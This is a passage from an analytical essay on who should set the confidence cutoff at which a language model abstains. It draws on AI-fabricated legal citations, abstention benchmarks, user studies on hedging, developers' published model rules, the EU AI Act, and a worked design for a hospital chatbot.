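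The total also depends on how thoroughly people search for cases. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712. By October 2026 the database held 939 matters from before 2026, so more than 200 of them had been added later. Growth in the total may reflect more use of AI, closer checking by courts, better reporting or worse tools.

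### A brief written with a professional tool

The errors in *United States v. Farris*, decided on 3 April 2026, came from Westlaw's CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had appointed Steven Howe to represent John Farris, who was challenging his sentence for drug trafficking. According to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, Howe told a staff member to upload court documents to CoCounsel and generate first drafts. He did not check the results well enough, and the main brief contained inaccurate quotations and misstated what courts had held.

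The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026) reports that the judges became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". Howe admitted using AI. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment for his work on the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). It did not decide his client Farris's challenge to the sentence Farris had received.

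Other sanctions vary widely. Charlotin's entries for May 2026 range from warnings to a penalty of $22,749. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court limited its sanction of a former federal prosecutor to a public reprimand because he had already suffered professional consequences. The law firm Kegler Brown concludes from *Farris* and a Seventh Circuit decision that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish failures to verify.

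### What lawyers must check

According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 tells lawyers to understand the risks of generative AI, verify its outputs and supervise its use. American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, some banning AI-generated filings and others requiring disclosure.

New and proposed rules make the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a court rule change that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing must represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, and the State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty to verify. These rules apply to each citation, however the error arose, and none sets an acceptable error rate for a tool.

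Such a duty could justify a looser cutoff, as the pharmacist's check did for drug doses. Suppose a correct citation saves a lawyer 20 minutes of research, checking it takes 5 minutes, and the lawyer loses 6,000 minutes (100 hours) to sanctions and repairs if a false citation reaches the court. With a check, a correct citation saves a net 15 minutes, and a false one loses 5 minutes plus, on average, 6,000 minutes times the chance that the check misses it.

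| False citations that the check catches | Gain if right (minutes) | Average loss if wrong (minutes) | *L* | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 6,000 | 300 | 0.997 |
| 90% | 15 | 605 | 40 | 0.976 |
| 99% | 15 | 65 | 4.3 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 15 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The vendor can loosen the cutoff much only if lawyers check citations almost perfectly, and this shifts work from the vendor to the lawyer. Checking a hundred citations takes more than eight hours, whether they are right or wrong. If the vendor sets the cutoff at 0.25 on the assumption that lawyers check everything, a lawyer who behaves like Howe faces the risks in the first row of the table while using the cutoff in the last row. Self-represented litigants may lack both the training and the database subscription to check properly.

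How well a check works also depends on the kind of error. Anyone with access to a legal database can quickly check whether a case exists. But a lawyer has to read the case to see whether it supports the proposition, and also determine whether it is still good law. The 933 matters involving real authorities show that this step often fails.

### Three tasks in one product

A lawyer may use one product to find authority, summarise a contract and think of arguments. The cutoffs in the table again rest on assumed gains and losses. The cutoff for finding authority comes from the 99% row above. For the contract summary, a correct statement saves 10 minutes, and checking a statement against the clause takes 2 minutes. The check misses one mistake in 200, and each missed mistake loses 2,000 minutes. For brainstorming, a useful idea saves 30 minutes, and any idea takes 3 minutes to consider.

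| Task | Result of an error | Ease of checking | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing authority | Sanctions, harm to the client | Slow, because the lawyer must read the case | 0.81 |
| Summarising a contract | Bad advice, a missed obligation | Quick for each statement, slow for omissions | 0.60 |
| Brainstorming arguments | A few wasted minutes | Quick, because the lawyer judges the idea directly | 0.10 |

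A single cutoff of 0.81 would make the product withhold most of the long shots that make brainstorming useful, while a single cutoff of 0.10 would put many false citations in briefs. An operator can instead set a different external cutoff for each function. The task can also change within a conversation. Once a lawyer decides to use a speculative argument in a brief, the authority cited for it needs to meet the strict cutoff.

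A cutoff applies only to what the model writes, so it does not catch what a summary leaves out. A summary can omit a termination clause without stating anything false, and a stricter cutoff can cause more omissions by removing doubtful but important points. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore shows reviewers possible omissions as well as unsupported claims. Errors about a document can be as serious as false citations. New Mexico's high court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

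### One false citation in a good answer

Suppose an answer contains ten citations, nine with a 99% chance of being right and one with a 40% chance. The average is 93%, so an answer scored by the average would pass a 90% cutoff. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 37%. A score for the answer's conclusion could be even more misleading, because the conclusion may well be correct even when a citation is wrong.

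If the software scored the whole answer by its chance of containing no error, it would withhold the nine good citations too, as with the biographies described earlier. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for judging each consequential claim against the authority offered for it, considering the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. Claim-level confidence or conformal filtering could then flag the one doubtful citation for the lawyer to read. The software should flag or remove the claim together with its citation, because deleting only the citation would repeat the fault that Magesh and colleagues suspected in Westlaw's tool.

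## Everyday use: measurements of released models and studies of users

People who ask a chatbot when a film came out, or whether a museum opens on Mondays, hardly ever state a confidence cutoff. The model then uses the default it learned in training. Developers rarely publish that default as a number, so outsiders have to infer it from how often the model answers, errs and abstains.

### What released models do when nobody states a cutoff

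Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, to reward abstaining over guessing. The model answers factual questions about business, health, law, software and other fields from memory. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the error penalty *L* is 1.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic's models led because they gave fewer wrong answers, while OpenAI's and xAI's models placed high because they gave more right ones.

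The best scores have risen a lot since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and 79% right, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. The table compares it with four models tested on the previous version, which also included questions that most models had come to get right. The wrong-answer figures come from subtracting rounded scores, so they may be off by a point.

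| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Selective risk | Better than never answering if *L* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% | 6.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 25% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 28% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% | 1.5 |

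GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, but it answered nearly every question and got almost four in ten of its answers wrong. In a later edition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Fable 5.1 scored 43. Astra was less accurate than Fable 5.1, so it must have made fewer mistakes, and its lead would grow if mistakes were penalized more heavily.

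Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which divides the wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not get right. For Fable 5.2 this rate is about 57% (12 of 21), although only 12% of all its responses were wrong. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest, 8%. It is a tiny model that probably knows few of the answers and declines most of the questions.

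Gemini's low rate does suggest a different default. Only Fable 5.2 scored above 64, so a model with a 4% hallucination rate got at most about 66% of the questions right and left at least about a third unanswered or partly answered. If it got 60% right, it would have got 1.6% wrong and would be a better choice than Fable 5.2 at any error penalty above about 1.8. If it got only 40% right, the penalty would have to exceed about 4. Gemini may also know fewer facts, or be better at recognising which ones it knows, so these figures can't give its exact cutoff. But a person who switches from one app to the other gets a much more cautious assistant without asking for one.

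The default can also change when a developer updates a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the benchmark's public questions. It gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the two models know about the same amount, the additional answers were right roughly half the time. Such answers barely change the score at a penalty of 1, but at a penalty of 9, every ten of them would lower the total by about 40 points.

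OpenAI's GPT-5-mini offers a similar comparison. Kalai and colleagues found that it abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists earlier SimpleQA results for what is apparently the same model, with 52% abstentions, 22% right answers and 26% wrong answers. The additional answers in the earlier test were again right about half the time. Both comparisons fit a default cutoff near 0.5, though a change in the model or its settings could also explain them.

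Some products let users choose how long the model reasons, but this setting has little effect on the model's cutoff for abstaining. When Fable 5.2 went from "high" to "max", correct answers rose from 77% to 79% and wrong answers fell from about 13% to 12%.

Closed-book tests overstate the errors in products that search the web, and most people don't ask about obscure facts. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error, and measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The sample also omits errors that nobody noticed. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%,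 but a model can lower such a rate by declining more questions or by knowing more, and users would experience the two very differently.

### How people respond to uncertainty

Experiments suggest that people partly adjust their trust to the confidence stated in a model's answers, and that the way it is stated makes a large difference. The default would matter less if they adjusted fully.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers contained first-person uncertainty, as in the paper's title, participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also answered more questions correctly, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker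 effects that could be due to chance.

Without such cues, people tend to trust models' answers too much. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the same answers. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence brought people's estimates closer to the model's actual accuracy and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a later experiment with 308 participants, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

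Showing users more detail about a model's uncertainty does not always help them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, compared uncertainty shown for individual tokens, for the relations stated in an answer, and for the answer as a whole. Marking uncertainty on tokens made people agree with the AI more but did not seem to help them find its errors. Showing it for relations or for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. People who saw it marked on relations also said they relied more on the AI, and they clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

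Token marks may fail partly because an unlikely word is often just unusual phrasing. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested highlights in AI-written code with 30 programmers. Highlighting the least probable tokens did not help the programmers, but highlighting the tokens they were most likely to edit made them faster.

Readers also judge uncertainty without a display to show it. In a study for the design of *U-Lens* (2026), participants read long answers from a language model, highlighted the passages that seemed uncertain, and explained what they might do about each one. A hedge prevents a mistake only if the reader notices it, interprets it and then decides to check.

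People may also dislike expressions of uncertainty that help them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that the human ratings developers use to train models are biased against answers that express uncertainty. A developer who sets the default cutoff by user satisfaction will therefore probably set it too low for users who would face serious consequences from a mistake.

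### Whether users could set a cutoff themselves

The experiments above changed what people saw but didn't let them move a cutoff, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people would choose one. Two older lines of research give reasons to doubt that people would choose well.

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York was the only city where most people chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. Others thought it would rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. "90% confident" is ambiguous in the same way, because it does not tell the reader which set of answers is right nine times in ten. How often a language model is right when it states that confidence depends heavily on the mix of questions.

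Most people would also probably leave the cutoff at its default. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 experiments and found that making an option the default increased its uptake by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The experiments covered choices such as organ donation and green electricity, not chatbots, but a cutoff deep in a settings menu is unlikely to get more attention than those choices did.

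For the people who do change it, precision matters less than avoiding the extremes. Take a user for whom one mistake cancels three right answers, so that the ideal cutoff is 0.75, and assume as before that the model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Over a thousand questions, the results would be:

| Cutoff chosen | Right | Wrong | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 375 | 125 | 0 |
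| 0.6 | 320 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 219 | 31 | 125 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 5 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A cutoff from 0.6 to 0.9 keeps about two-thirds of the possible benefit. But a user who picks 0.99 because it sounds prudent gets almost no answers, and one who keeps the default of 0.5 does no better than without the model. A control with three settings, labelled with terms such as "best guess", "balanced" and "careful", would serve this user about as well as a slider with a hundred. The product could also avoid percentages by asking the user how many right answers would make up for one wrong one.

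### Why the setting is a poor guide to the stakes

A developer might instead choose the cutoff for the user, setting a loose one for a general chat app and a strict one for a medical product. But people ask many kinds of questions in the same chat app, including medical ones. OpenAI tests Astra, its general model, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that covers topics such as emergency referrals.

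Sorting questions by subject doesn't solve the problem either, because the stakes vary as much within a subject as between subjects. The penalties below are assumptions.

| Subject | Casual question | *L* | Cutoff | Question with more at stake | *L* | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Which film won in 1994? | 0.5 | 0.33 | The same, for a printed quiz | 9 | 0.90 |
| Homework | A hint for a practice problem | 1 | 0.50 | A date to copy into a graded essay | 4 | 0.80 |
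| Travel | Which district has good cafés? | 0.5 | 0.33 | Is my passport valid for long enough? | 49 | 0.98 |
| Health | How long does a cold last? | 2 | 0.67 | Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets? | 99 | 0.99 |

The travel question about a passport needs a stricter cutoff than the health question about a cold. In the trivia row, the same words are put to different uses. Someone who uploads a photo and asks whether a mushroom is a chanterelle may want to label the picture or cook the mushroom, and a model given only the photo and the question cannot determine which. The person asking often knows, but has no reason to mention it.

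The table also shows that a single default cutoff can be far from what some questions need. A default near 0.5 suits the hint for a practice problem but would be dangerous for the ibuprofen question, unless the model treats such questions differently without being told to.

### Hedging instead of withholding

When the developer cannot know the stakes, the model can give its doubtful answer and say clearly that it is unsure. The user, who knows how much a mistake would matter, can then decide whether to rely on the answer. If the model says "I'm not sure, but it may be the Production Guild of Great Britain", the user also has a name to look up in seconds, which "I don't know" would not provide.

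How well this works depends on how many people heed the hedge. Suppose a hundred people ask about PGGB and the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. Most are just curious and have a penalty of 0.5, so they gain an average of 0.4 points each by using the answer. The others need to be right and have a penalty of 9, so they lose an average of 3 points each if they rely on it. Those in this second group who heed the hedge ignore the answer and score zero.

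| People with a penalty of 9 | Abstain | Plain answer | Hedged, half of them heed it | Hedged, all heed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 36 |
| 20 of 100 | 0 | −28 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 of 100 | 0 | −62 | −17 | 28 |

The hedged answer does better than the plain one in every row, provided that the curious people still use it. Whether it does better than abstaining depends on how many readers heed the hedge. Kim and colleagues found that hedges reduce overreliance but don't eliminate it, which suggests that some but not all readers heed them.

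Hedges also have to vary with the model's confidence. If a model attaches the same caution to every answer, readers can't tell which ones to check, and they will probably stop noticing the caution. Hedges based on a poorly calibrated score would appear on the wrong answers.

At very high penalties, even a well-placed hedge is not enough. Someone with a penalty of 99 who relies on the same 60% answer loses 39 points on average, which cancels the benefit to 97 curious people. It is therefore better for a model to withhold a doubtful answer about combining medicines and refer the user to a pharmacist, even if most users would have read the warning.

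## Published rules and arguments on who should set the cutoff

The right cutoff depends on how much a mistake matters, so whoever sets it also decides whose losses count. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave and whose instructions take priority.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Rules that only OpenAI can set come first, followed by instructions from operators (whom OpenAI calls "developers"), then instructions from users, and finally guidelines. Context alone can override a guideline, as in a quiz game where everyone expects guesses.

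The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) makes expressing uncertainty a guideline, so a user can get a guess by asking for one, and an operator can tell the model to abstain more often. If their instructions conflict, the operator's normally prevail. An operator who wants every question answered could therefore overrule a user who wants answers only when the model is 90% sure.

OpenAI says its model should express uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. If the model lacks "sufficient confidence", it should use a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. OpenAI does not define "sufficient", and it tells the model to avoid percentages unless the user or operator asks for them.

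OpenAI also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model that can hedge needs two cutoffs, one for giving a hedged answer and a higher one for dropping the hedge. Suppose a confident right answer earns 1 and a hedged one earns *h*, while a confident wrong answer loses *L* and a hedged one loses *m*. Hedging beats abstaining when *p* exceeds *m*/(*m* + *h*). Dropping the hedge is better still when *p* exceeds (*L* − *m*)/(*L* − *m* + 1 − *h*). The table uses *h* = 0.8 and *L* = 9.

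| Loss from a hedged wrong answer (*m*) | Hedge above | Drop the hedge above | Reply about PGGB (60% likely to be right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.98 | Hedged answer |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.96 | "I don't know" |

Both rows are consistent with OpenAI's ranking but lead to different replies. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, call a shorter version of the ranking "vague".

OpenAI's examples narrow the choice a little. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash (a string of characters that a program computes from text) of the word "gremlin". The model should recommend a tool, and giving a wrong hash is a violation even if the model hedges. On a hard competition problem, replying "This question is too hard for me" is also a violation, but admitting failure after several attempts is only a minor issue, so the model should try before it abstains.

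OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). On 29 October it reorganised the Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of these is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the new edition with the old one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged; guidelines are still weak defaults (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

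A published default doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models, now old, from six developers against more than 100 statements about intended behaviour and found gaps of up to 20%.

### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

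In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules and give no numerical cutoff for abstaining. They do not want "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, and they want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. The section on honesty lists calibration as a component, as Mowshowitz shows in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

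Under Claude's constitution, Anthropic sets the outer limits on Claude's behaviour, operators can adjust that behaviour within those limits, and users can adjust it within what the operator allows. An operator or user can therefore ask for a stricter or looser cutoff, though the constitution does not treat the cutoff as a separate setting. Claude should examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

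The two companies differ more on whether an operator can hide uncertainty. An operator can explicitly override OpenAI's default against misleading users, although OpenAI's usage policies may forbid the result. Anthropic treats honesty as part of ethics, which it ranks above helping operators, so an operator would probably find it harder to make Claude present a doubtful answer as certain than to make an OpenAI model do so.

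Askell and Carlsmith also write that the case for rules over judgement is strongest when errors have severe consequences, because rules are predictable and violations are easier to identify. By this standard, a tool that gives drug doses should have a fixed confidence cutoff, while a general chat app can leave more to the model's judgement.

They warn that training even a narrow behaviour can have broad effects. A model taught always to recommend professional help, even when this does not help the person, might learn to prioritise protecting itself. Training a very strict cutoff into a general model carries a similar risk. For example, an R-Tuning model trained on factual questions declined most school mathematics problems.

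### Confidence information from the API

An operator can apply an external cutoff only to a confidence score, and OpenAI's published message format has no field for one. In the 2025 Spec, a message has fields for the sender's role, the recipient, the content and some settings, and the only setting listed is the maximum number of tokens. OpenAI notes that its public API (the interface operators' software uses to access the model) may differ from this. An operator can ask for a confidence percentage in the prompt, but the model writes it as ordinary text, with the overconfidence described earlier.

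Some OpenAI models have also provided token probabilities, which researchers used to study GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These probabilities may be less informative for models that reason at length before replying. Such a model has usually reached its answer before it starts writing it out, so the answer's tokens can have probabilities near 1 even if the reasoning was wrong. OpenAI hides that reasoning from operators, though it may show them a summary.

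Newer products for professionals cite sources. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced healthcare configurations that can search a medical evidence index and return cited findings, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A citation helps a doctor check an answer, but software can't compare it with a cutoff of 0.99. Operators who get no usable score from the API have to build one, as described earlier.

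### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers, who put an AI system on the market, and deployers, who use one in their work. A hospital that buys a chatbot is normally a deployer. The main duties on accuracy and oversight cover only high-risk systems, such as those that triage emergency patients and AI in medical devices that need outside approval, so they don't apply to a trivia chatbot.

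Under the original timetable, these duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

The law sets no error rate and never mentions an abstention cutoff. The last column of the table gives inferences from its general duties.

| Who | What the Act requires | What this implies for a cutoff |
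|---|---|---|
| Provider | An appropriate level of accuracy, with the accuracy figures in the instructions | Figures for coverage and selective risk at each cutoff on offer, because both change with it |
| Provider | Information on the system's purpose, limits and known risks, and on how to interpret its output | An explanation of what a score of 0.9 means and for which questions |
| Provider | A design that lets people understand its limits, resist overreliance, and disregard or stop it | A visible score or hedge would help, but the Act does not specifically require one |
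| Deployer | Use according to the instructions, competent human overseers, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months | Cutoffs within the range in the instructions, and a record of each decision |

A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A hospital that moves the cutoff within a range the provider has assessed should therefore remain a deployer, but one that loosens it beyond that range might take on the provider's duties. This gives a provider who wants to sell an adjustable cutoff a reason to test the whole range, as with the clinical software discussed earlier.

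### The developer's case

Developers have the best access to the model. They can test it on many kinds of questions, retrain it, and measure how each update changes its errors. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes such tests for OpenAI's Model Spec. A developer's default cutoff also protects users when an operator is careless.

Critics can object that a default cutoff of 0.5 hides a value judgement. It assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and a developer has no special authority to decide that for a patient. OpenAI acknowledges that the model often cannot tell whether an operator's product has a separate user, let alone how much that user would lose from a wrong answer.

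Developers can reply that some default is unavoidable and that their rules are public. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". But publishing a ranking of outcomes discloses only part of the judgement. A developer could also publish the confidence level at which its model switches from abstaining to answering, with results at several error penalties, so that outsiders could challenge the cutoff.

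### The operator's case

Operators know the task. For example, a hospital knows whether a pharmacist checks each dose, and a law firm knows whether a draft is for brainstorming or filing. Operators can also label questions from their own users, which matters because cutoffs calibrated elsewhere often miss their targets. They are often liable for errors, so they have a reason to take them seriously.

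Their incentives are weaker if someone else bears most of the harm. Suppose a wrong answer does 9 points of harm but the operator pays for only 3 of them. The operator's best cutoff is then 0.75 instead of 0.9. With chances of being right spread evenly from 0 to 1, a thousand questions give these totals:

| Cutoff | Right | Wrong | Total for the operator (*L* = 3) | Total for everyone (*L* = 9) |
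|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 219 | 31 | 125 | −62 |
| 0.90 | 95 | 5 | 80 | 50 |

The looser cutoff earns the operator 45 more points but leaves everyone as a group worse off than if the system never answered. An operator who also pays a nurse for each referral has a further reason to loosen the cutoff. If that payment equals 1 point, the operator's best cutoff falls to 0.5.

OpenAI gives operators broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict users too much will lose customers. This argument addresses the worry that products will be too cautious. It is less convincing for products that answer too much, because customers notice an "I don't know" at once but may never notice a wrong answer. It also assumes that users choose the software, which hospital patients rarely do.

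Liability is a better reply if it covers the harm. If victims can trace only one mistake in three to the operator, the payment for each traced mistake must be three times the harm to restore the cutoff of 0.9. Where tracing is difficult, a minimum cutoff and regular audits of released answers would work better than lawsuits.

### The user's case, and people outside the conversation

The user often knows things that nobody else does, such as whether a date is for a bet or a visa application. The user also bears the consequences of many of the errors. Both companies emphasize users' autonomy, which supports giving users some control over the cutoff.

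Users may choose badly, however, because most people keep defaults and many misunderstand percentages. Plainly labelled settings would not help someone who doesn't realise that a question is dangerous, such as someone asking about ibuprofen without knowing that it can interact with other medicines. Limiting how far users can loosen the cutoff protects them in such cases and still lets them tighten it.

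Users also have no right to accept risks for other people. Suppose a driver asks whether it is safe to drive after taking a new medicine. The driver sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 2 points, which gives a cutoff of 0.67. If the expected harm to other road users adds 17 points, the penalty rises to 19 and the cutoff to 0.95. The driver can't waive those 17 points, so someone else has to set the minimum cutoff.

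Strict minimums can harm third parties too. A bystander helping an unconscious stranger may need the best available answer at once, and the stranger would suffer if the model abstained. The minimum should therefore depend on the task and the value of abstaining, instead of applying to a whole subject such as medicine.

### A hospital chatbot with three layers

The developer, the deploying organization and the user have different strengths, so the decision can be divided among them. Suppose a hospital gives its clinicians a chatbot. The developer supplies a confidence score and reports how often answers at each confidence level were right, for which kinds of questions, and over what range of cutoffs. The hospital recalibrates the score on its own labelled questions and sets a minimum cutoff for each task. Clinicians can raise the cutoff but can't set it below that minimum.

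Ordinary software then applies the higher of the floor and the clinician's setting. Stating the cutoff in the prompt would be a poor substitute, because models follow stated cutoffs unreliably. The floors in the table come from the earlier calculations for drug doses and patients' questions, rounded where necessary.

| Task | Hospital's floor | Clinician's setting | Score of the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
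| Dose, pharmacist checks, no hurry | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.992 | Withheld |
| Dose, pharmacist checks, emergency | 0.80 | None | 0.86 | Released with its score |
| Explaining blood pressure tablets | 0.80 | None | 0.84 | Released |
| Explaining blood pressure tablets | 0.80 | 0.60 (no effect) | 0.70 | Withheld |

The main objection to a rule that only allows tightening is that a clinician sometimes needs a doubtful answer quickly. The hospital can handle this by defining emergencies as a separate task with its own floor, as in the emergency row. Clinicians then get a looser cutoff by declaring an emergency, but the hospital has tested that cutoff in advance and can see who uses it.

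Setting the floor for routine doses requires a lot of data. Certifying a 1% error rate at one setting takes 299 released answers without an error, as shown earlier. If clinicians can choose among three settings and the guarantee must cover all three, each setting needs 408 error-free answers. A strict setting that releases one draft in five would need about 2,040 labelled questions to release that many. If the hospital can't collect enough questions, or too many of the answers are wrong, the chatbot should send routine dose questions to a pharmacist.

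A clinician who always chooses the strictest setting creates more work for the pharmacist and may delay treatment, so the hospital should monitor how often the system abstains and what happens when it does.

**What to log.** For each question, the hospital should record:

- the question, the task label, and whether software or a person chose that label;
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the recalibration;
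- the draft answer, including one that the system withheld, with its raw and recalibrated scores;
- the floor, the clinician's setting and the resulting decision;
- what the clinician did, and any later correction.

The hospital needs the withheld drafts to tell whether the floor is too strict. The log will contain health data, so few people should have access to it. It may also be incomplete because, for instance, OpenAI can add system messages that operators don't see. The hospital should therefore regularly rerun a fixed set of test questions to detect changes that its records would miss.

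**Who answers for an error.** Suppose a patient receives a wrong dose that passed the floor. The log should help to locate the fault.

| What went wrong | Evidence | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The score was too high on questions the developer had tested | Answers scored above 0.99 are wrong far more often than the developer reported | Developer |
| The floor was too low, or the calibration set did not resemble these patients | The score works as the developer reported, but not on this ward | Hospital |
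| The clinician entered the wrong weight or ignored a warning | The question or the action conflicts with the patient's record | Clinician, and the hospital if its screens or workloads made the mistake likely |
| None of these | Errors are within the accepted 1% | Hospital |

Some of the harm will fall under the last row even if everyone does their job. With 20,000 released doses a year, an error rate of 1% means 200 wrong doses. If the pharmacist catches nine in ten, 20 reach patients. The hospital accepted that rate when it set the floor, so it should plan to compensate those patients instead of looking for a clinician to blame.

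This division is a proposal, and courts would apply their own national law. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a harmed patient can claim against the manufacturer of defective software. Member states must apply it to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A party that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer, which is another reason to keep the hospital's floors within the range that the developer tested.

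Clinicians should not be liable merely for leaving the cutoff at the hospital's floor. Otherwise they would have a reason to tighten it on every question, and the hospital's choice of floor would no longer matter.
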